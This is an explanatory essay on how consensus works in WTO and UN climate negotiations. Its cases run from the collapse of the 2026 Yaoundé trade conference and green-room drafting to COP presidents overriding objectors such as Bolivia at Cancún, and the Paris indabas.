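A block usually leaves existing policy in place, but at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, a block ended a policy. Since 1998 WTO members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books and software. The promise always had an end date, and members had to renew it by consensus, usually every two years, so any member could end it by refusing to renew. This time it was due to expire at the end of the conference or on 31 March, whichever came first.

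The end date also helps explain why the governments fought more over the length of the extension than over the promise itself. A two-year extension would let each of them bargain again in 2028, which a permanent one would rule out. The United States wanted a permanent extension, while several developing countries wanted to keep the option of taxing a growing part of their imports.

According to *MC14*, a report for the Third World Network (Kanth, 2026), the United States first sought a permanent moratorium on e-commerce duties, then ten years, then a single-digit number of years. Brazil wanted two years. On the last day, 29 March, diplomats drafted an extension of four years plus a buffer year. Brazil then offered four years with a review halfway through, but nobody supported the proposal, according to *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal over e-commerce duties* (Le Poidevin,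 2026). The conference was due to end at one in the afternoon but broke up early the next morning without a decision, and the moratorium lapsed.

Other decisions failed with it. Developing countries had tied the moratorium to a second one, which protected governments from certain intellectual property complaints over measures that broke no WTO rule. The United States opposed renewing that one, and it lapsed too. Ministers had largely agreed on a plan for talks on reforming the WTO, but IISD reports that its adoption depended on a deal over e-commerce duties. The plan went back to Geneva unadopted. Within four days, members had again made decisions depend on one another, as they had under the single undertaking, which they had dropped years before.

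The participants disagree about who was responsible. The American trade office, USTR, said in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members had agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye blocked them. A Brazilian diplomat told Le Poidevin that "the US wanted the sky", and that nobody could predict what e-commerce would look like in four or five years. Unnamed sources quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil's objection pushes crunch WTO talks down to the wire* (2026) gave another motive: Brazil, a large farm exporter, was protesting at the lack of progress on agriculture. Its foreign minister had complained about this in his speech the day before.

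Delegates who spoke to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, blamed American tactics, saying that the United States had made everything else depend on the moratorium while weakening the texts that other members cared about. One minister complained that a single member had deleted 70 per cent of an already short draft, apparently the one on agriculture. Le Poidevin quotes a diplomat as saying that the American trade representative made delegates uncomfortable by warning of "consequences" if he did not get a long extension. Kanth's sources are anonymous and the Third World Network campaigns for developing countries, so his account has a slant, as does the American press release.

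According to the official texts published in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the director-general, told delegates shortly before midnight on the last day that the draft on e-commerce was "still missing some important numbers". This makes it unlikely that 164 members had already reached a finished agreement. Most members would probably have accepted four or five years, and Brazil did refuse the draft that came closest to passing. But by the end Brazil was offering four years, and the two sides still disagreed only about a buffer year and a review clause. The United States and its supporters rejected Brazil's offer. Under a consensus rule either refusal was enough to prevent a decision, so calling Brazil the blocker depends on treating the American draft as the starting point.

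The conference chair, Cameroon's trade minister, said "we ran out of time". But six months later, his government complained in a paper, quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), that at each of the last four ministerial conferences most ministers had gone home after about two days, before the decisions began. This left few people with the authority to approve a last-minute compromise.

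The General Council has met at least three times since then and has not restored the moratorium. In May, Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Brazil kept its objection, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). In July, the chair promised new consultations after the summer, as the EU (2026) noted in its statement to the meeting. The October meeting also ended with no decision on the moratorium or reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Smaller delegations complained that month that they could not keep up with the number of meetings on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

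Governments are now free to tax downloads, though the United States says dozens of them, including nearly all its major trading partners, have promised it they will not. On 30 November Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any of the WTO's negotiating areas. Members' ministers are next due to meet in 2028.

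## Green rooms and the small groups that draft the deals

Small groups write most WTO texts, but any member can block one. In a meeting of all 166 members, a single round of three-minute statements takes more than eight hours. A group of 30 needs an hour and a half.

Negotiators also want privacy. The economist Kent Jones explains in *Reconstructing the WTO* (2015) that governments treat access to foreign markets as a gain and access to their own as a cost. If a minister offers a tariff cut in public, the industry that would lose protection will object before anyone knows what the country will get in return. In a closed meeting without minutes, the minister can try out an offer and drop it if nobody responds.

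### How a text reaches the whole membership

Diplomats call this kind of invitation-only meeting a green room. The term comes from the GATT era, when the director-general invited a few delegations to a Geneva conference room known by its colour. Amrita Narlikar, a scholar of trade negotiations, notes that some observers instead trace the term to the theatre, where actors get ready in a green room before going on stage.

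Jones (2007), in *Regionalism and the Problem of Representation in the WTO*, says green room meetings usually include between eight and 35 members, represented by ministers or senior negotiators. The director-general or the chair of the relevant body decides whom to invite, when to meet and what to discuss. Odell (2005), in *Chairing a WTO Negotiation*, notes that members have given chairs only a limited role in building consensus, but control of the guest list gives chairs more influence than that role suggests. The list varies with the subject, though the United States and the European Union are always on it. Adding one government can mean dropping another, especially when a chair calls a meeting at short notice in a crisis.

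The countries that draft a deal then have to win over the other members in stages. From the late 1970s until the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, the United States and the European Community usually agreed first. They took their agreement to other rich countries, then to the more influential developing countries, and finally to the rest. During the Doha Round, Brazil and India replaced Japan and Canada in the core group, which made even the first agreement harder to reach.

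Once a green room has a text, the chair presents it to an informal meeting of all heads of delegation. Governments that were not in the green room can object at this meeting without formally blocking anything. If the text gets through, it goes to the General Council or the ministerial conference for adoption. The treaty's definition of consensus applies only at this last stage. By then, a member that took no part in the drafting may have little choice but to accept or refuse the whole text.

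### Speaking for others

A government outside the room can still have some influence if it belongs to a coalition with a government inside. *New Faces in the Green Room* (Patel 2007) lists nine coalitions involving developing countries that formed between 1973 and 1994, and 22 that formed between 1995 and 2007. The African Group works on many subjects, while the G20 of developing countries (not the G20 of large economies) deals only with agriculture. African Group members take turns as coordinator, and Brazil always coordinates the G20.

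A coalition's coordinator takes the group's position into the green room and reports back to the other members. Coalitions meet daily during ministerial conferences, so their members can react while the talks are still under way. GATT diplomats tended to see coalitions as a threat to the trading system, but WTO members and officials now include them deliberately, because each can speak for many governments. Patel thinks this has improved developing countries' access, but a coordinator may put its own interests before the group's. For example, Brazil, a large farm exporter, speaks for a coalition that includes India, which wants to protect its farmers from imports.

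Some reformers have proposed making this kind of representation official. In 2000 Jeffrey Schott and Jayashree Watal suggested a consultative group of twenty seats, some for large traders and the rest for regions. Jones tested whether the members of each region had enough in common for one of them to bargain for the others. He set out nine separate seats, one of them for the EU, and twelve regional groups. For each group he calculated the average and standard deviation of members' income per head, ratio of trade to GDP, trade barriers, and revealed comparative advantage in seven categories of goods. The standard deviation shows how far members differ from the average, and revealed comparative advantage shows whether a product makes up a larger share of a country's exports than of world exports.

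Some groups shared an export interest, such as farming in the two African groups and clothing in South Asia. But tariffs and export patterns varied widely within most groups, and the South Asian seat would have had to represent both India and the Maldives. Jones concluded that regional seats would have limited use unless members first integrated their economies much more closely, as EU countries have. He favored guaranteeing a place in the green room for any position that enough members had declared they supported.

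*Green room politics and the WTO's crisis of representation* (Jones, 2009) reports the criticism that attendance at green rooms tends to favour large and rich members. Jones's figures measure whether members' interests match, not who gets into the room.

### Failure in Seattle and success in Doha

In late 1999 ministers met in Seattle to launch a new round of trade talks. The American trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, chaired the conference and relied on green rooms for the hardest subjects. African ministers, who had not been in most of these meetings, said they would not join a consensus on the result, and several Latin American and Caribbean governments took a similar position. The conference ended without launching a round.

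*Seattle Debacle*, a critique by IATP, an American institute that campaigns on farming and trade, blames the green room for the failure of the Seattle talks. It quotes Barshefsky's admission at the close that "the WTO has outgrown the processes appropriate to an earlier time".

But ministers also failed to agree for other reasons. In *WTO Failure in Seattle and the Implications for Future Negotiations*, a memorandum written a week later, Nguyen (1999) mainly blamed a complex agenda that a year of preparation in Geneva had left unresolved. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, members put forward 802 proposals before Seattle and approved none of them. It attributes the failure to deep divisions over labour standards, the environment and development, which admitting more countries to the green room would not have settled.

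Two years later, in Doha, ministers did launch a round. Stuart Harbinson, Hong Kong's ambassador and chair of the General Council, had prepared the draft declaration in Geneva. Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003) quotes an unnamed delegate who complained that 20 developing countries had asked for changes in writing and Harbinson "simply said no". The delegate gives only one side, and the publisher is a campaign group, but evidently some governments felt ignored before Doha as well.

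ERIA, a research institute for ASEAN and East Asia, credits the launch of the Doha Round to the shock of the failed Seattle conference and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which many governments wanted to show solidarity. It adds that neither would have mattered without the determination of the WTO's director-general, Mike Moore. Ministers also used ambiguous wording to put off the dispute over investment that later broke up the Cancún conference. Less than two years after the launch, Moon (2003) described a "stunning lack of progress" in *From Seattle and Doha to Cancun*.

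The political scientist John Odell first studied the two conferences together in a working paper, *Making and Breaking Impasses in International Regimes* (Odell, 2003). *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations* (Odell, 2010) bases its explanation of how deadlocks break on each party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what it expects to get if the talks fail. In this account, a party will refuse any deal that it thinks is worse than this alternative. If the alternative gets worse, the party will accept less and become more willing to look for solutions that benefit both sides, instead of trying to win concessions for nothing. Odell found that such changes were common in WTO talks and were probably critical to breaking deadlocks.

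Doha fits this explanation. A second failure might have discredited the WTO, and the September 11 attacks made failure look even worse. But two conferences are too few to show that this was the cause, because the draft, the chair, the agenda and the political mood had also changed. Negotiators' views of their alternatives are also hard to know except from their behavior, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

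The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations. The consensus rule and the approximate size of the membership were the same both times, so neither can account for the difference in outcome. And if Harbinson did ignore 20 governments, a conference can succeed even when some members feel excluded.

### Equal vetoes and unequal markets

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* gives a less flattering account of how small groups get everyone else to agree. Steinberg argues that governments launch trade rounds largely by following the rules. Every member can refuse an agenda that leaves out its concerns, so agendas are broad. The most powerful members also learn at this stage what the others want and will tolerate, and the United States and the European Community have used that information to dominate the drafting. Members take on binding obligations only when a round closes, and by then bargaining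 depends on power. Each member still has one veto, but the largest traders can offer or withhold access to far bigger markets. Steinberg calls this unequal influence invisible weighting.

Suppose a deal would be worth 20 in total to a large trader and a small one, compared with their position today. If talks fail, the large trader can gain 8 from bilateral agreements and the small one can gain 2. The deal is therefore worth 10 more in total than failure. If they split that 10 evenly, the large trader gets 13 and the small one gets 7.

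Now suppose the large trader can credibly threaten to restrict its market without hurting itself, so that failure would leave the small trader 4 worse off than today. The deal is now worth 16 more than failure, and splitting that difference evenly leaves the large trader 16 better off than today and the small one 4 better off. The small trader still has its veto but has lost almost half its gain. A tougher opponent could make it accept a loss of 3, since refusing would leave it 4 worse off. Steinberg therefore argues that a consensus reached through power may leave some members worse off than before.

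The United States and the European Community carried out a threat of this kind at the end of the Uruguay Round. They joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, so any country that refused the new package, including its rules on intellectual property, would have lost its treaty rights in the world's two largest markets.

Even so, weaker members have held out. Wolfe and Ungphakorn distinguish between material power, which at the WTO can come from being a major trader, and institutional power, which the consensus rule gives every member. African and other poor countries used institutional power in Cancún when they refused talks on investment. At Doha, a coalition of developing countries won a declaration that WTO patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

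According to Odell, a coalition's threat to block is more believable if it has many members, they want the same things, and they include a powerful country that might block alone. The coalition on medicines held together, but another in his account split and gained little.

These episodes limit Steinberg's argument without refuting it. In Cancún the poorer countries blocked an outcome, which is easier than obtaining one. The declaration on medicines came at the launch of a round, when Steinberg expects rules to matter more than power. His claim about how rounds close has not been fully tested since 1994, because members have not completed another round. India came closest to providing a counterexample in 2014, when it reopened a finished deal and got better terms, but its large market makes it a poor example of a weak member. Jones's *Reconstructing the WTO* argues that the growth of India,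 Brazil and China produced an effective counterweight to the United States and the European Union, and that stalemate was the more likely result. Market size probably still affects bargaining power, but more countries now have markets large enough to let them refuse a deal.

### Defending the green room

Diplomats from rich countries say that the director-general controls green rooms and that the results do not always favour their countries. Jones writes that the meetings seem necessary in an organisation as large as the WTO. Members left outside also keep their veto, though it protects them less when the text is a package. Robert Wolfe, whom Jones quotes, suggests a more demanding test: every member should trust at least one person in the room to represent its views accurately and report back.

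After Seattle, members moved towards this without changing the rules. Chairs made more effort to tell outsiders what had happened, coalition representatives gained places in the room, and ministers promised in the Doha declaration to negotiate transparently. Members adopted none of the several proposals for a permanent steering or advisory body of 20 to 30 governments. At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, a small group of leaders drafted the main text, which caused similar resentment. The French hosts of the Paris talks in 2015 ran more open meetings.

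### Complaints before and at Yaoundé

Several disputes over process before the WTO's 2026 Yaoundé conference concerned steps taken well before any formal decision. The General Council's chair wrote a deliberately minimal draft declaration and told members who wanted to add to it to secure consensus first. Naidu objects that consensus normally comes out of discussion in a WTO body, and that the chair was demanding it before discussion could start. A small delegation would have had to win over 165 other members without a meeting to do it in. The chair justified the approach by saying that members had shown no readiness for another line-by-line negotiation.

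The diplomat leading the talks on WTO reform consulted mainly in small groups. The General Council's chair called three meetings of the whole membership on reform, but members could speak at only one of them. An early draft of the reform plan stated that the diplomat leading the talks was solely responsible for it. A later draft omitted that statement, which Naidu thinks could make it look as if members were starting to agree on the plan.

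Members also had less control over the conference programme than the rules suggest. They had to approve the agenda by consensus, but it named no substantive issues. The director-general set out which subjects ministers would discuss and who would lead the sessions in a separate document that did not need consensus.

Conference participants told Goh (*MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, 2026) that the organisers managed the discussions poorly and left repeated concerns unanswered. At the closing session, Brazil disputed the report of the minister who had led the farm talks, saying it left out a proposal close to the original draft.

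Goh also reports that the United States apparently pressed the African Group to accept a permanent ban on e-commerce duties, making this a condition for extending a law that gives many African exports duty-free entry to the US market. Goh was writing for the Third World Network and relied on anonymous informants. If the account is accurate, the United States used access to its market in the way Steinberg describes, but it still did not get a permanent ban.

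## Overriding a lone objector in the UN climate talks

Chairs at the WTO treat a formal objection as blocking a text. At the UN climate conferences, some presidents have declared a text adopted while a government was objecting to it or holding up its nameplate to object. The president usually cannot put the text to a vote when a government objects. But the parties have never defined consensus, so the president has some room to decide that it exists.

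### The rule the parties never agreed on

The climate convention required the first COP, which met in Berlin in 1995, to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. Officials drafted ordinary UN rules, and negotiators accepted nearly all of them, but not draft Rule 42, on voting. The rule appears in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) in square brackets, which usually mean that the parties have not agreed on the wording, and has two versions. Under Alternative A, the parties would make every effort to reach consensus and, if they failed, would decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Alternative B would require consensus on every matter of substance except money, which a two-thirds majority could decide.

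A single party can stop a text when there is no voting rule, but under Alternative A it would take 67 of today's 198 parties, if all of them voted.

At the last preparatory session, in February 1995, Venezuela, Kuwait, Colombia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Iran, China and Zaire preferred Alternative B, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. The European Union, Japan, Brazil and several others wanted Alternative A, with a three-quarters majority required to adopt protocols, the further treaties that parties can add to the convention. The small island states wanted a two-thirds majority to be enough for protocols too.

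The oil exporters' real concern was a protocol. The island states and Germany had already proposed drafts with binding emission targets for rich countries, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to be able to block them. In *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, Depledge (2024) describes how American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised the two governments. The lobbyists passed notes to their delegates during meetings, until the chair of the preparatory talks, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

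Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* calls this an act of sabotage. But the oil exporters had help from donor countries, which did not want to be outvoted on money. The United States and France were among those insisting on consensus for financial decisions. Other delegates suggested a double majority, of donors and of recipients, but the United States and some EU countries refused that too. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, then proposed a three-quarters vote on everything, including money. Depledge reports that this had no chance because donors would always have lost such votes. The oil exporters could accept votes on money but not on emissions, while many donors had the opposite preference.

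Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, presided in Berlin and consulted on Rule 42 for two weeks without success. The COP decided to apply the draft rules without it, and every COP since has done the same. Rich and poor countries had each kept a veto over what they cared about most, so neither had a strong reason to reopen the question. Thirty-one years later, UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026), for the conference in Antalya, still listed "Adoption of the rules of procedure".

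Other provisions let the parties vote on a few matters. A three-quarters majority can amend the convention, and a simple majority can overturn a president's ruling on a point of order. Governments avoid even these votes. To choose a city for the convention's secretariat, delegates at the Berlin conference held three rounds of what was plainly a secret ballot, and Bonn won. Estrada called it an "informal confidential survey" and insisted it was not a vote.

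### Copenhagen takes note

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets. Khor (2009) reports in *Copenhagen ends by only “noting” an Accord after much wrangling* that on the last day the Danish hosts gathered the leaders of 26 countries in a closed meeting. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final terms. Their Copenhagen Accord provided for national pledges to cut emissions, without fixing the amounts, and for some international review of progress.

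The Danes then asked the full conference to adopt the Accord as a COP decision. Reuters' *Some poor nations slam accord* (2009) quotes Tuvalu's delegate, Ian Fry, as replying that his country "cannot accept this document". Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua also objected. Depledge counts six objectors, while Circle of Blue's *Climate deal not accepted by all but Copenhagen conference makes it ‘operational’* counts seven. The objectors thought the Accord far too weak and resented being left out of the drafting. Some wanted to file it as a "miscellaneous" document, according to the eyewitness blog *Sleepless in Copenhagen* (2009). This would have given a text agreed by presidents and prime ministers the same standing as a submission from any single government.

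As chair, Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, repeatedly reversed his own rulings, according to the magazine Third World Resurgence. *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023) repeats the common view that his unfamiliarity with the rules contributed to the failure. During a break, the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, met some of the objectors in private. The conference then agreed on a decision that only "takes note of the Copenhagen Accord".

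Third World Network explains that, in UN usage, a body that "adopts" a document approves it, one that "welcomes" it expresses a favourable view, and one that "takes note" of it does neither. Delegates argued for several more hours about what they had just done, while Ban told them they had "sealed the deal".

The objectors kept the Accord from becoming a COP decision, but more than a hundred governments later associated themselves with it, and many submitted pledges. A year after the objections, the parties met in Cancún to decide whether to bring those pledges into the formal process.

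### Bolivia objects in Cancún

The Mexican hosts of the 2010 conference consulted much more widely than the Danes had, but they too presented a finished text at the end. *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections*, Raman's report for the Third World Network, gives the fullest account of the night. The presidency circulated its main draft at about five in the afternoon on 10 December, gave delegates about three hours to read the package and told them to take it or leave it. When Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister and the COP president, returned to the hall, much of the audience gave her a standing ovation.

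Bolivia's ambassador to the UN, Pablo Solón, objected to both parts of the package, one for the parties to the Kyoto Protocol and one for the COP. He said the texts referred to a list of rich countries' emission targets in a document that did not yet exist. If the list merely repeated the Copenhagen pledges, he said, emissions would fall only 13 to 17 per cent below their 1990 level and the world could warm by 4°C. He also said that the text's own goal of 2°C gave only an even chance of stabilising the climate, and that nobody would put a child on a plane with those odds.

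Cuba and Ecuador shared several of Bolivia's complaints, and Nicaragua asked for a last effort to accommodate everyone, but none of them joined the objection. Many delegates feared that a second failure would end the climate talks, much as trade ministers had feared another failure like Seattle.

Espinosa took the Kyoto Protocol text first. She said that the record would reflect Bolivia's concerns, and brought down the gavel. Solón protested that consensus required that no one explicitly reject the decision. "You can only take note," he told her, adding that even the Danish presidency had not dared to gavel through a decision over an objection. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity, much less a right of veto, and that she could not disregard 193 parties that wanted the decision. The Green Party of Canada's *Bolivia takes the floor. We cannot violate the rules we have agreed*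 reproduces notes taken in the hall that give much the same exchange.

The COP then turned to its own text. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its sixteenth session* (2011), Bolivia's representative said that his delegation opposed approval and asked the president to respect the UN's practice on consensus. He repeated this in a second statement, after which "the President declared the decision adopted".

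### Was there a consensus?

Bolivia argued that a text passes by consensus only if nobody formally objects, so its own formal objection meant there was no consensus. Since the COP had no other way of adopting this text, Bolivia concluded that the text had not passed.

The official report records Bolivia's opposition twice, which settles the point about its objection. The definition of consensus also has good authority. UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017) quotes a 2002 opinion by the UN's Legal Counsel, its chief lawyer, which, like the WTO treaty, makes consensus depend on there being no formal objection. Under that opinion, a state may put its disagreement on record as long as it does not formally object or challenge the existence of consensus, but Bolivia did both.

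Espinosa answered that consensus requires everyone to have a hearing, and that Bolivia had had one. Hearing everyone is good practice, but it cannot be the whole definition of consensus, because a president could then override fifty states after listening to them. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, offered a different defence in the hall, saying that the practice of the climate talks had been "general agreement rather than consensus". The Legal Counsel's 2002 opinion had already rejected that distinction, treating "by consensus", "by general agreement" and "without a vote" as synonyms.

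Defenders of the ruling can also point to earlier climate meetings. In 1992 the chair of the negotiations, Jean Ripert, gavelled through the convention itself while Malaysia and members of OPEC were asking to speak. Merkel did the same in Berlin in 1995 with the mandate for what became the Kyoto Protocol. The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani, quoted in DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, distinguishes these cases from Cancún because opposition at the earlier meetings was imminent but not yet expressed, whereas Bolivia had objected repeatedly. Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, judged that Cancún stretched the concept of consensus further than ever before in the climate talks.

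The history of voting rules also supports Bolivia. According to DIPublico's analysis, some governments at the Law of the Sea conference would accept consensus only with a fallback vote, because they feared that a small minority would otherwise have a veto. They must have thought that a few objections, or even one, could stop a text. Similarly, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would have had little reason to oppose a fallback vote in Rule 42 in 1995 if a president could declare consensus despite their objections. A year after Cancún, Mexico itself and Papua New Guinea proposed adding a voting rule to the convention.

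The best reply to Bolivia is that the other parties accepted the ruling. The draft rules place the president under the COP's authority, and UNFCCC (2025), a newer guide for presiding officers, describes the parties as the ultimate interpreters of those rules. Had Bolivia appealed on a point of order, a simple majority could have settled the matter, and Bolivia would have lost. Governments then treated the Cancún Agreements as valid and set up the Green Climate Fund under them.

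This explains why the decision took effect but does not show that there was a consensus. If a majority can decide whether consensus exists, the parties have a form of majority voting, which they have refused to adopt since 1995. The UN General Assembly overruled Albania in much the same way in 1965, but under voting rules that the COP lacks.

No court has tested the ruling. Solón said Bolivia would take the matter to every international body it could. Black (2010), who covered the conference for the BBC, noted that it was unclear whom Bolivia could sue: the UN, the convention or the Mexican government. No court has automatic power to review COP decisions, so the lack of a judgment against Espinosa is weak evidence that she acted lawfully.

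Most commentators who welcomed the result did so for non-legal reasons. Wagner (2010), in *The rule of consensus doesn’t mean unanimity*, wrote for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, that legal scholars would argue over Espinosa's sentence for years while most economists would applaud it. Vihma thought that the COP was deciding in a "legal vacuum", but that it needed substantive decisions more than tidy procedure if governments were to keep taking it seriously. Rietig and colleagues believe that letting Bolivia block the text would have irreparably damaged the climate talks. By their own account of good practice, however, there is no consensus if a state formally objects and will not stand aside, which means stating its disagreement and then letting the text pass. They recommend that presidents openly ask an objector whether it will stand aside. Espinosa asked Bolivia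 to let the conference proceed, and Bolivia refused.

Bolivia seems to have been right under the usual UN definition of consensus. In a 2025 guide, the climate secretariat's lawyers give presidents advice that would have ruled out what Espinosa did. A president who is unsure whether a delegate is formally objecting should stop and ask, and cannot proceed by consensus if the answer is yes. The guide has no legal force, so a future president could still do what Espinosa did.

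### How many objectors, and how powerful

Espinosa said that one country could not stop 193, but she did not say how many could. DIPublico's analysis points out that if the parties agreed that, say, three objections were too few to block a decision, they would have created a voting rule. If they leave the number open, presidents may treat a great power's objection differently from a small state's.

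The best-known disputes do not show a clear threshold.

| Meeting | Who objected or wanted to | Objected aloud before the decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1992 | OPEC members, Malaysia | No, waiting to speak | Adopted |
| Berlin, 1995 | OPEC members | No, waiting to speak | Adopted |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six or seven states | Yes | Noted |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Yes | Adopted |
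| Doha, 2012 | Russia, Belarus, Ukraine | No, waiting to speak | Adopted |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua | No, waiting to speak | Adopted |
| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia, United States | Yes | Blocked |
| Baku, 2024 | India | No, waiting to speak | Adopted |
| Belém, 2025 | Colombia, Panama | No, waiting to speak | Adopted |

Whether a government gets to state its objection seems to matter more than how many governments object. In the table, presidents went ahead in all six cases where the objector was still waiting to speak, but in only one of the three where it had spoken. Three states failed to stop a text in Doha, while the same number succeeded in Katowice, where they refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. The table includes only the disputes that people remember, and it greatly understates how often states block because most blocked texts, as at the WTO,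 never reach a final meeting.

The Doha conference showed that a president can override a powerful state, though doing so may have drawbacks. The conference had to extend the Kyoto Protocol to 2020. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine opposed new limits on the use of surplus emission allowances, which all three held in large amounts. The president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, ignored Russia's request for the floor and gavelled the package through. According to Rietig and colleagues, he said he had decided to adopt a majority decision, and that more discussion would have opened "Pandora's box". Christiana Figueres, then head of the climate secretariat, said Russia's objection had been "very clear to everyone". She meant this as a defence, but it is close to an admission that there was no consensus.

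Al-Attiyah had a lawful alternative for at least part of the package. The extension was an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which allows three quarters of the parties present and voting to adopt an amendment if efforts at consensus fail. Three objectors could not have blocked it in a vote. But Al-Attiyah apparently found it easier to avoid looking at the Russian delegation than to hold the first substantive vote in the history of the climate talks.

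Russia retaliated six months later, at the June 2013 session in Bonn, by demanding that the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, which prepares decisions for the COP, add an item on decision-making to its agenda. Without an agreed agenda, the body did no substantive work for the whole session. The main group of developing countries tried to force a start with a point of order, but the chair, Tomasz Chruszczow of Poland, ruled that the debate should continue. When the group challenged his ruling, he called for a show of hands. Most delegates seem to have abstained, perhaps because they had little experience of voting, and the ruling stood.

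Rietig and colleagues treat the blockage as possible retaliation for Doha. Russia could reply that it had good reason to ask for a discussion of the rules, because its request to speak had been ignored. Russia got its agenda item later that year, and the item was still on the agenda in Antalya in 2026, although Depledge describes the yearly consultations on it as a formality. Bolivia did nothing comparable after Cancún. With only one case of each kind, it is hard to say whether this was because Bolivia was weaker or because it chose not to obstruct.

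A dispute outside the climate talks partly supports the worry about unequal treatment. In March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that could adopt it only by consensus. Mexico proposed going ahead anyway, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus, and Nigeria, Japan and several Latin American countries agreed. Russia called this a "manipulation of consensus", and it was only then that the president ruled that one state could block the text, according to DIPublico's analysis. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, whereas the COP has no such body to turn to.

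### When the gavel falls

Under the secretariat's 2025 guide, a statement counts as a formal objection only if a party makes it explicitly at the moment of adoption. This gives a president who expects an objection a reason to gavel the decision through quickly. Once the gavel has fallen, the draft rules allow the COP to reconsider a decision at the same session only if two thirds of the parties present and voting agree. If all 198 parties vote, an objector needs 131 others to reopen a decision it could have blocked alone before the gavel fell.

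A delegate can try to interrupt with a point of order, which takes precedence over all other business. The delegate signals it by tapping the country's nameplate with a hand to make a T, but the president may miss the signal or ignore it. DIPublico's analysis calls it an abuse of office to deny states the floor to keep them from objecting, and suggests that presidents who do this know they lack a consensus.

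In Paris in 2015, the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, declared the Paris Agreement adopted before he gave Nicaragua the floor. Unlike Al-Attiyah, he could not have put the text to a vote, because the convention sets no voting majority for adopting a new treaty of this kind. Nicaragua lost its chance to object before the agreement was adopted, but it could still refuse to be bound by it, and it stayed out until 2017.

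India had less protection in Baku in 2024, when the talks set a goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. India considered this far too little. Its delegate, Chandni Raina, said that India had told the presidency beforehand that it wanted to speak before the adoption. The president, Mukhtar Babayev of Azerbaijan, gavelled the text through first. Raina then said that India opposed it, and part of the hall applauded. The decision stood, and because it needed no ratification, India had no later chance to refuse it.

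In Belém in 2025, the parties adopted the main political text without objection. The Brazilian president of the conference, André Corrêa do Lago, then went through the other decisions quickly. Panama said he had ignored its request to speak before he gavelled through a text on adapting to climate change, and Colombia made the same complaint about a text on cutting emissions. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) reports that several Latin American countries and the European Union supported Panama, and that Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting for an hour.

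After taking legal advice, he apologised to Colombia, Uruguay and Chile for the lapse but said the conference could not reopen the decision, according to The Energy Mix's *‘Empty Deal’ at COP30 as Petrostates Blocked Progress on Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026). He offered to let them raise the issue again in Bonn six months later. Colombia was overridden either way, though his apology suggests that he had missed the nameplates rather than ignored them on purpose.

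Colombia had wanted stronger language on moving away from fossil fuels, just as Bolivia had wanted deeper emission cuts in Cancún. A president who overrides an objector can therefore be protecting a weak text from a state that wants a stronger one, although governments that complain about the consensus rule usually have oil exporters in mind.

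## The indaba meetings that led to the Paris Agreement

A COP president is less likely to face a lone objector at the final meeting if governments have had a real chance to change the text earlier. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, the French hosts tried to give them that chance through meetings called indabas. An indaba is a gathering at which Zulu or Xhosa leaders try to settle a matter that affects their community. The word means "business" or "matter" in Zulu, according to Program on Negotiation's *New Negotiation Tactics for Your Multiparty Negotiation Toolkit*. A South African delegate explained in DNA India's *Paris climate talks negotiators turn to South African model of public participation* (2015) that anyone may attend, but only the principal elders and headmen sit at the table. This small group decides after everyone has had a hearing.

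### Durban and the huddle

South Africa brought the indaba into the climate talks when it hosted the COP in Durban in 2011. An interview published by the International Association of Facilitators describes the indaba as an emergency measure to keep the talks from collapsing, but the presidency was already holding indabas in the first week. Even with the indabas, governments were still reading prepared statements instead of engaging with one another after four days of talks, according to Sage Magazine's *Speaking but not listening*.

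The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 November* (2011) describes several kinds of indaba in Durban, from report-back meetings in the plenary hall to talks among more than 50 ministers around a table. The ministers seemed to be missing the chance of a deal, and some governments pressed the presidency to do more brokering itself. The presidency responded with papers that set out the options in tables. Early on the last Friday, a fairly closed indaba of 26 parties began working out the final terms. The group that drafted the Copenhagen Accord had been about the same size, but the parties in the Durban group represented the main negotiating blocs.

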